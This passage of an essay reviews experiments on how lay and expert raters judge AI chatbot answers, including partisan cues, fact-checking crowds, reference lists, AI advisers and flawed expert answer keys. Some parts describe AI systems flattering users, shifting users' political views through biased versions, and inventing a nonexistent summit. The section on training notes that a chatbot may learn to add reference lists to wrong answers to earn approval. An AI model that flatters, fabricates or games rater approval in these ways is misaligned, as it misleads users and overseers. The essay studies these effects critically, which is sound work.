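Ordinary users usually know which chatbot they are using, unlike the participants in these two studies. The chatbot's name is a cue if users can infer something from it about the answer's political leaning or quality. The same search found no test in which people rated the same answer to a contested political question with and without the model's name, but several experiments are similar.

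In *@Grok Is This True?*, the closest study that used real names, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by two AI systems, Grok and Perplexity. When people knew which system they were reading, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's. Questions about premium caps have a right answer less often than fact-checks do, so partisanship might matter even more for those questions.

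Grok's name may also mislead. Renault and colleagues found that the people who asked Grok for fact-checks on X were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. Yet when Westwood and colleagues hid the models' names, both Republicans and Democrats rated models from xAI, the company that makes Grok, as the second most left-leaning. Stray and colleagues later found that a newer version of Grok had almost no lean on average, though it leaned left on some issues and right on others. A Republican who assumed that Grok shared his views on every issue would be making a mistake like heuristic projection. A model's name is also usually a less stable cue than a lobbying group's name, because a company can replace the system behind a model's name within months.

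Labels can change how people judge identical material. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (*Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, 2025) showed 2,011 Americans pairs of headlines and varied whether each was attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or an invented outlet called "AI News". People strongly preferred outlets on their own side. They trusted "AI News" about as little as outlets on the other side, even though they might have expected a machine to be neutral.

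*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT. Warning participants that it was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. One version of the warning told Republicans that left-leaning training material had skewed the system and told Democrats that right-leaning material had, so at least one group was misinformed. Ratings might not respond the same way, but if they do, a politician could lower a model's approval by attacking it as biased, even if its answers didn't change.

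Simply telling people that they are dealing with an AI seems to have little effect on their judgments. A chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 when it was not labeled as AI and by 13.1 when it was. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but it had little or no effect on how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was. Similarly, participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) trusted a commenter labeled as AI about as much as one with no label (2.93 and 2.83), but they trusted one labeled as human more (3.69).

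*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested more specific warning labels, which said that an AI system tended to flatter its users. The labels made people think the system slightly less objective and trustworthy, but had limited effect on how far they followed its advice. The experiment was not about politics, but it suggests that a developer should not treat a fall in approval after a label as proof that raters have become better judges.

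Hiding company names keeps a company's reputation out of the ratings, which helps when a developer wants to compare the answers themselves. It also removes a cue that might have been useful, for example if one company had a good record on insurance questions. Blind ratings therefore measure how well raters judge unaided, and provide little evidence about whether a good cue-giver would bring their judgments closer to those of informed raters.

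### Will raters punish misleading arguments?

Stray and colleagues hope that approval from both sides will keep answers honest. They expect people to reject weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other, so an answer would need a fair case for each side to score well. They cite evidence from crowds of fact-checkers but leave tests on contested questions to future research.

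For this to work, somebody has to notice the error and have a reason to object. Opponents of a cap have a reason to object to the chatbot's claim that few insurers would leave. But if only one opponent in ten knows the claim is false and lowers their rating from 0.70 to 0.20, the opponents' average rating falls by just 0.05. Supporters have less reason to look for the error, because it helps their case.

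False claims that both sides like are a harder problem. Suppose one answer falsely says that state law already guarantees insurance for drivers with old cars. Supporters of a cap find this reassuring, and opponents take it as a sign that no cap is needed. Lay raters on both sides give this answer 0.70 and an honest alternative 0.65. Informed raters on both sides would give the false answer 0.50 and the honest one 0.65. Lay raters would therefore choose the false answer, and both sides would approve of it equally.

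A language model sorted the written comments on default answers that participants had strongly disliked. It found complaints about one-sidedness in 49% of the comments, selective use of evidence in 8% and false facts in 6%. Raters evidently can object to errors, but these figures do not show how many errors they missed. The answers may have contained few false statements, and recognizing a wrong statistic takes more knowledge than recognizing that an answer argues for one side.

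Misleading answers may also change the views of the people judging them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics, some of them unfamiliar, with an ordinary version of ChatGPT or one with a liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties tended to move toward the bias of the version they used. Stray and colleagues asked for people's positions before showing them answers, so an answer could not change which group they were counted in. They could still have approved of an answer because it had persuaded them.

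### What expert panels can add

Lay readers find it especially hard to mark an answer down for omissions, because an answer can leave out important points without saying anything false. In the slant study, people saw an Alibaba model's answer as left-leaning when it argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Most Americans have heard those arguments and could notice that they were missing. Ruth has never heard what happened to insurers in other states, so she would not notice if an answer left it out.

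Trained reviewers can check an answer for missing information. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) tested chatbots' answers about voting in the American midterms and found that 16% were accurate but left out something important to a voter, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity. A first-time voter might have given many of these answers the top rating. Voting rules are a matter of record, though, and reviewers would find it harder to agree on what an answer about premium caps must include.

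Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* argues that crowds of ordinary raters cannot judge whether an answer fairly presents competing views or is as confident as the evidence allows. Forum AI has an interest in this conclusion because it is building a system based on expert ratings. Its staff ask specialists in fields such as intelligence, journalism and foreign policy what makes a good answer, and turn the replies into criteria. The specialists try the criteria on real answers, and the staff revise them until the ratings are consistent. The staff then adjust an AI judge, which can rate far more answers than the specialists could, until its ratings resemble theirs. The hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel and to Forum AI's leaders.

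Forum AI's specialists have judged more than 12,500 answers from four chatbots. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, written by one of those specialists, reports that 90% of answers to questions about the midterms had a material flaw, such as a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation of foreign state-controlled media. ISD used different questions and standards, and judged that 12% of answers could seriously mislead voters. Some of the difference must come from what each organization counted as a flaw, so expert ratings also depend on criteria that outsiders may dispute.

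Hall argues for lay judgment on grounds of legitimacy. Hall does not want a few experts, companies or officials to decide which worldview a chatbot should adopt, and warns against an "'expert'-driven monoculture" about what counts as evidence. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, on matters Hall describes as unrelated to this research.) Stray and colleagues add the practical argument that approval helps predict whether both sides will keep using the same source, because people who approved of an answer also tended to say they trusted the AI and would use it again.

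But trust helps Ruth only if the answers are reliable. In a poll described in *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, 59% of voters who already used AI for political information said they trusted its answers. If Forum AI's specialists are roughly right about how often the answers are flawed, many of these voters trust answers they would rate lower if they knew more.

Expert panels have their own problem with orientation. Forum AI aims for the central tendency of its specialists' judgments, which suits a factual question such as what caps did to insurers in other states. But on whether cheaper insurance is worth having fewer choices, the panel's central judgment may be far from Ruth's, as it may be with Oregon's panels of voters. Including both parties on the panel doesn't solve this if the parties don't disagree about insurance.

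Developers could instead ask experts for their own position on each issue and report the two sides' ratings separately. Stray and colleagues have published their 1,600 answers and the lay ratings, so experts who support a $15 minimum wage could rate the minimum wage answers that lay supporters have already rated, and opponents could do the same. If lay and expert supporters disagreed about an answer, the experts' written reasons would help show whether the lay raters had missed a fact or the two groups cared about different things.

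## Rating AI answers that can be right or wrong

People can disagree about whether a premium cap is a good idea partly because they want different things, but the number of insurers that left another state after it imposed a cap is a matter of fact. If the chatbot says that two left and the true number is nine, the answer is wrong for drivers and shareholders alike. An informed rater of any orientation would mark it down, so Ruth's verdict can now be judged by the same standard as everyone else's.

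Following a source becomes simpler too. In the earlier example with two answers on a line, Ruth stood 0.10 away from a consumer group that misread the answers 10% of the time, and by following it she matched the informed verdict 82% of the time. On a question of fact, that distance wouldn't matter as long as Ruth wanted a true answer, and she would match the informed verdict 90% of the time, limited only by what the group knows.

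Orientation can still mislead Ruth in two ways. A source that gains from her mistakes has a reason to lie to her, unless a penalty or a check deters it. Ruth may also believe the wrong source because she likes its politics, as people did when they chose whom to consult about shapes.

### Crowds against professional fact-checkers

News stories allow a direct test because lay people and professional fact-checkers can rate the same ones. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged as possibly needing a check. Three professionals researched each article for up to half an hour. The lay raters, 1,128 Americans from MTurk, each read only the headline and opening of 20 articles and did no research.

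The professional fact-checkers' accuracy ratings of headlines had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average rating of 22 lay people, balanced between the political parties and able to see the publisher's name, had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. With eight lay raters, the correlation was 0.58, not significantly below 0.62. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd can match the fact-checkers. The match held only for averaged ratings, and individual raters often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

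The comparison flatters the crowd somewhat. The 0.62 is between one professional and another, while the 0.66 is between the crowd and an average of three professionals, which is easier to agree with because some of their individual errors cancel. If a fourth professional had a correlation of 0.62 with each of the other three, the correlation with their average would be

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72.

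So the crowd of 22 came close to one more professional but did not quite equal one.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) had less hopeful results in *Moderating with the Mob*. They collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular stories, roughly 90 lay ratings for each, and found that crowds could not match professionals. Two of the researchers, Zeve Sanderson and Joshua Tucker, reported the figures and compared the two designs in *A Modest Ox* (2021).

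| | Articles flagged by Facebook | New articles from low-quality outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 207 | 135 |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What lay raters read | Headline and opening | Full article |
| How professionals compared with each other | Correlation of 0.62 | 72.8% agreement |
| How crowds compared with professionals | Correlation of 0.66 | Below 63% agreement |

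The right-hand column shows how often one professional, or a crowd's most common verdict, agreed with the professionals' most common verdict. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. Machine learning models that combined the lay answers in more complicated ways reached 68% at best, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4% for the same articles. The crowd's answers therefore contained information that a simple vote missed.

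The choice of outlets is a more likely explanation for the worse result than reading the full article. Facebook's set included mainstream news, which Sanderson and Tucker say people judge much better than stories from low-quality sites. Reading the full article probably does not explain the result, because lay panels in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) did better with the full article than earlier panels had done with the headline and opening.

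The age of a story may also matter. When a false story is a year old, fact-checkers and newspapers have had time to expose it, and some raters will have heard that it is false. They would then be repeating an informed source's verdict, even though no one showed it to them when they rated the story. This may not carry over to AI answers, but if it does, Ruth might do well on a claim about a famous old insurance scandal and badly on one about a law that took effect last week.

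Lay raters can also consult evidence instead of relying on what they already know. The study of crowdworkers and evidence measured how well panels agreed with held-out ratings from journalists. A panel that read the full article could outperform one journalist, a panel that also read links to evidence could outperform two, and a panel whose members searched for their own evidence could outperform three. Searching also reduced partisan differences between raters.

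That improvement takes time, which developers hope to save by using lay raters. In the study by Allen and colleagues, a rating took about 36 seconds, and ten ratings of an article cost around $0.90. A developer could have raters search only when quick ratings disagree, but would then miss the errors that fool nearly everyone.

Knowledge helped in both fact-checking studies, though it mattered less in a large crowd. People who scored well on political knowledge agreed more with the professionals, but Allen and colleagues found that a crowd of 26 such people was not significantly better than a mixed crowd of 26, because the mixed crowd's extra errors largely canceled out. Still, choosing knowledgeable people roughly halved the number of raters needed to agree with the professionals as much as the professionals agreed with each other.

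### When raters choose what to check

Unlike paid raters, who judge whatever the researcher gives them, volunteers choose what to check. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* that partisan motives can help, even though partisans might be expected to attack the other side whether or not it is right. Their reason was that checking takes effort and most people do not care enough about accuracy alone to do it.

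Suppose flagging a post takes 3 units of effort and spotting a falsehood gives a person 2 units of motivation. Someone with no interest in politics flags nothing. Someone who gets another 2 units from embarrassing the other party flags its false posts but not its true ones. If embarrassing the other party gave them 4 units, they would flag its true posts too. Partisan motives therefore help until they are strong enough to outweigh the effort of flagging by themselves, and we need evidence on whether real people's motives are that strong.

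In a survey, 2,380 Americans scrolled through 80 headlines and flagged any they thought false or misleading, giving a reason each time. Nearly a third flagged nothing. The more politically motivated half of the sample submitted 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines. The other half submitted 5,305, with 61.5% on false headlines. The motivated group was more accurate but also more biased, since a larger share of its flags were on headlines that favored the other party.

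The measure of political motivation combined dislike of the other party, extremity of views and political knowledge, so knowledge could explain part of the advantage. Martel and colleagues found the same pattern when they analyzed the three parts separately, but people who dislike the other party may also know more about politics, and the study did not test the effect of changing people's motives.

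They then looked at the first months of Community Notes, the program in which users of X, then called Twitter, write corrective notes on posts. Of the 4,025 people admitted, 74% wrote no notes. Fact-checkers reviewed 461 of the posts that users had flagged. Of the 801 flags from the more politically extreme half of the users, 632 (79%) were correct, meaning the fact-checkers also considered the post misleading. The more moderate half was equally accurate but made only 314 correct flags.

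About 83% of users' flags were on posts that favored the other side. Roughly 81% of those flags were right, compared with 71% of the flags on posts that favored the user's own side. This may be surprising, since people seem to need a better reason to criticize their allies. However, the researchers inferred each user's politics from the accounts the user followed, so some of the flags that appeared to be against a user's own side may have come from users they misclassified.

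A crowd drawn mostly from one party would rarely flag that party's false posts. The same could happen with the buttons that let chatbot users report a bad answer. Opponents of a premium cap would be quick to report the claim that few insurers had left, and supporters an exaggerated count of departures. This is an inference from social media, and it applies less to paid raters like Ruth, who have to rate every answer they see.

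A later version of the paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, adds that politically motivated users also gave high-quality ratings without harming the system's overall results. Displaying political views may be less helpful, since *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) concludes that overt political signaling limits what crowds contribute. But an openly partisan source may still be useful on a question of fact. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found that warnings from such sources can correct false beliefs.

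### Length, references and polish

Ruth usually has no fact-checker's verdict on an answer, but she can see how long it is, how well it reads and how many references it lists. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) studied how such features affect evaluators. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The questions in the first round were about real events, those in the second were about everyday problems, and many in the third were about things that did not exist.

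As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. They also confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. On a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat wrote 386, but the longer answer was not proportionately better. When asked about a summit on AI and democracy that never took place, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible sources that covered the summit's supposed topics but not the summit itself.

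The study had only three evaluators. All were academic researchers, so it does not show how lay people behave, though there is little reason to think lay people would be harder to impress. The questions and evaluation forms also changed between rounds, so the study cannot separate the effect of dense answers from that of fatigue or the new forms. A better experiment would show people the same wrong answer with and without a list of irrelevant references.

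A list of references differs from an endorsement because no person or group vouches for the answer. Ruth can ask what the consumer group wants, what it knows and what it would lose by lying, but she can't ask this of a list, so three of the four conditions for following a source do not apply. The list helps her only if good answers have such lists more often than bad ones do.

Training can destroy that connection. Suppose 60% of correct answers come with a long list of references, and 30% of wrong ones do. A list then doubles the odds that an answer is correct, which raises Ruth's estimate from 50% to 67%. If she and other raters reward lists, and the developer trains the chatbot on their ratings, it may come to add one to 95% of both its correct and its wrong answers. Ruth could then no longer use the list to judge whether an answer is correct. A penalty for lying would not prevent this,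 because nobody would have lied to her.

References have an advantage over length and polish because Ruth can open them. If an answer links to a state insurance department's list of departed companies, she can check the number herself. Reading the list makes her a little more informed, so she is no longer judging the answer by a surface feature.

### Labels that name an author

A label showing who wrote a text falls between a surface feature and an endorsement. It identifies a kind of author, who might be competent or honest, but does not mean anyone has vouched for the text. Two experiments on such labels seem to have conflicting results.

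In *Label Over Logic?*, 505 people each rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization, and the topics were fairly neutral. The comments were the same whatever the label said about who wrote them, and all were actually written by people with AI assistance. The table shows the average rating of the faulty comments on a five-point scale.

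| Label | Logic rating of faulty comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |

Sound comments averaged about 3.84, with little difference between labels. People rated faulty comments about 1.4 points below sound ones when there was no label, but only about half a point below when there was a human label. People who saw either label that put the human first spent about three minutes less on the task, yet were just as confident in their ratings. They seem to have trusted the author and read less carefully.

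In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The labels did not significantly change that increase, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it, although more than nine in ten of the people who saw a label believed it.

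The results conflict only over the human label. In both experiments, the AI label had about the same effect as no label. Gallegos and colleagues described both the AI and the human author as experts, which may have removed the reason to prefer the human. They also corrected any factual errors in the messages and asked the AI to argue from evidence. These messages may have been too good for a label to matter, since labels also made no difference to sound comments in the other experiment.

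The experiments also measured different outcomes, one using ratings of logic and the other support for a policy. These need not change together, because a person can notice a gap in an argument and still be persuaded by it. The second experiment also can't rule out a small effect. Among people who believed their labels, the message moved opinion 1.8 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human, a difference just short of statistical significance. Researchers could settle the matter by varying the label, the claim of expertise and the soundness of the argument in a single experiment.

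If labels make people more lenient toward bad arguments in particular, a developer cannot show that a label is harmless by testing it on good answers. The label's wording also matters. People were more lenient when the label said "human with AI assistance", which they took to mean human ideas that an AI had polished, but not when it said "AI with human assistance", which they took to mean AI ideas that a human had refined. Telling Ruth that a person had edited the chatbot's answer might therefore have little effect on her, though nobody in this experiment rated a chatbot's answer as such.

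### Advice from an AI

Ruth could also ask an AI whether the answer is right. The AI may know far more about insurance than she does, which is the condition that matters most on a question of fact. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well lay people use such advice. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first answered alone, then questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

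People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the model's original answers, because the researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model had answered exactly three correctly.

The researchers counted 72 cases in which a person ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. That count and the overall accuracy give approximate figures for the rest.

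| Model's original answer | Person ended up right | Person ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (576 questions) | 473 | 103 |
| Wrong (192 questions) | 72 | 120 |

People corrected 72 of the model's mistakes and rejected 103 of its right answers. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model itself gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed that the model contradicted itself, pieced together the right answer from its responses, or both.

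Always agreeing with the model would have raised the raters' scores, but their verdicts would then have given a developer no information about when the model was wrong. About 41% of the answers they rejected were wrong, compared with 20% of those they accepted, so their verdicts did give some information about the model's mistakes, even though they were less accurate than the model's own answers.

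Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a gap that chance could explain. But they were clearly more accurate when the model was wrong, and they generally moved less toward its answer. However, the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate overall.

In a second study, people read long answers from a stronger model and searched the web to check them. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. In the crowdworker study, by contrast, searching improved people's judgments. This is probably because people look for support when they already have an answer from a system they believe is usually right, while people judging a doubtful news story don't start with an answer. The crowdworker results also came from panels, in which individual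 mistakes can cancel out.

An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had more encouraging results. People working with a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model did worse. They think people may have succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people alone.

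An AI adviser's mistakes can favor one side even on factual questions. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, had three models, now outdated, rate the reliability of 2,302 news sites from their homepages. They compared the ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news outlets. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites, but all three were much more likely to label a reliable site unreliable if it leaned right. A rater who followed them would have doubted some accurate reports because of which site published them. Pooling raters' answers would not correct this bias if every rater asked the same model.

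### When the experts are wrong

Non-experts' corrections become less useful as models improve. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time, and people still reject 18% of its right answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones, about the same rates as in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Only about 4% of the answers they reject would be wrong. An expert would reject fewer right answers, but an expert's mistakes also matter more when the model makes so few.

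Say a developer gives this model 50 physics calculations and marks its answers against a key of experts' solutions, three of which are wrong. The model gets 49 right, including the three that the key has wrong, but scores 46 because its answers to those three don't match the key. A weaker model that repeats the key's three errors and gets 45 of the other 47 right scores 48. Grading lay raters against the same key would likewise favor those who shared its mistakes, as in the earlier example where Ruth copied an informed rater who was sometimes wrong.

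Careful experts can also disagree. The three fact-checkers in the study by Allen and colleagues put an article in the same category, such as true or misleading, only 49% of the time. The researchers discussed an initial set of articles with them and found that their disagreements were reasoned. Crowds were good at telling true articles from the rest when the three fact-checkers agreed, but noticeably worse when they didn't. Some apparent lay errors on the harder articles may therefore reflect uncertainty about the right answer.

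Averaging the ratings of several experts helps with disagreements of this kind. The average rating from a separate panel of four journalists correlated at 0.81 with the average from the original three fact-checkers, compared with 0.62 between individuals. But averaging does not correct a mistake that several experts have made in the same solution.

A developer can recheck every answer that conflicts with the key, which in the physics example would catch all three of the key's errors. This would miss any mistake that the model and the key share, because their answers would agree. Checking a random sample of the matching answers would find some of these mistakes. The developer can also use records instead of expert opinion where they exist. For example, it can learn how many insurers left a state by counting the companies in the state's licensing records before and after the cap.
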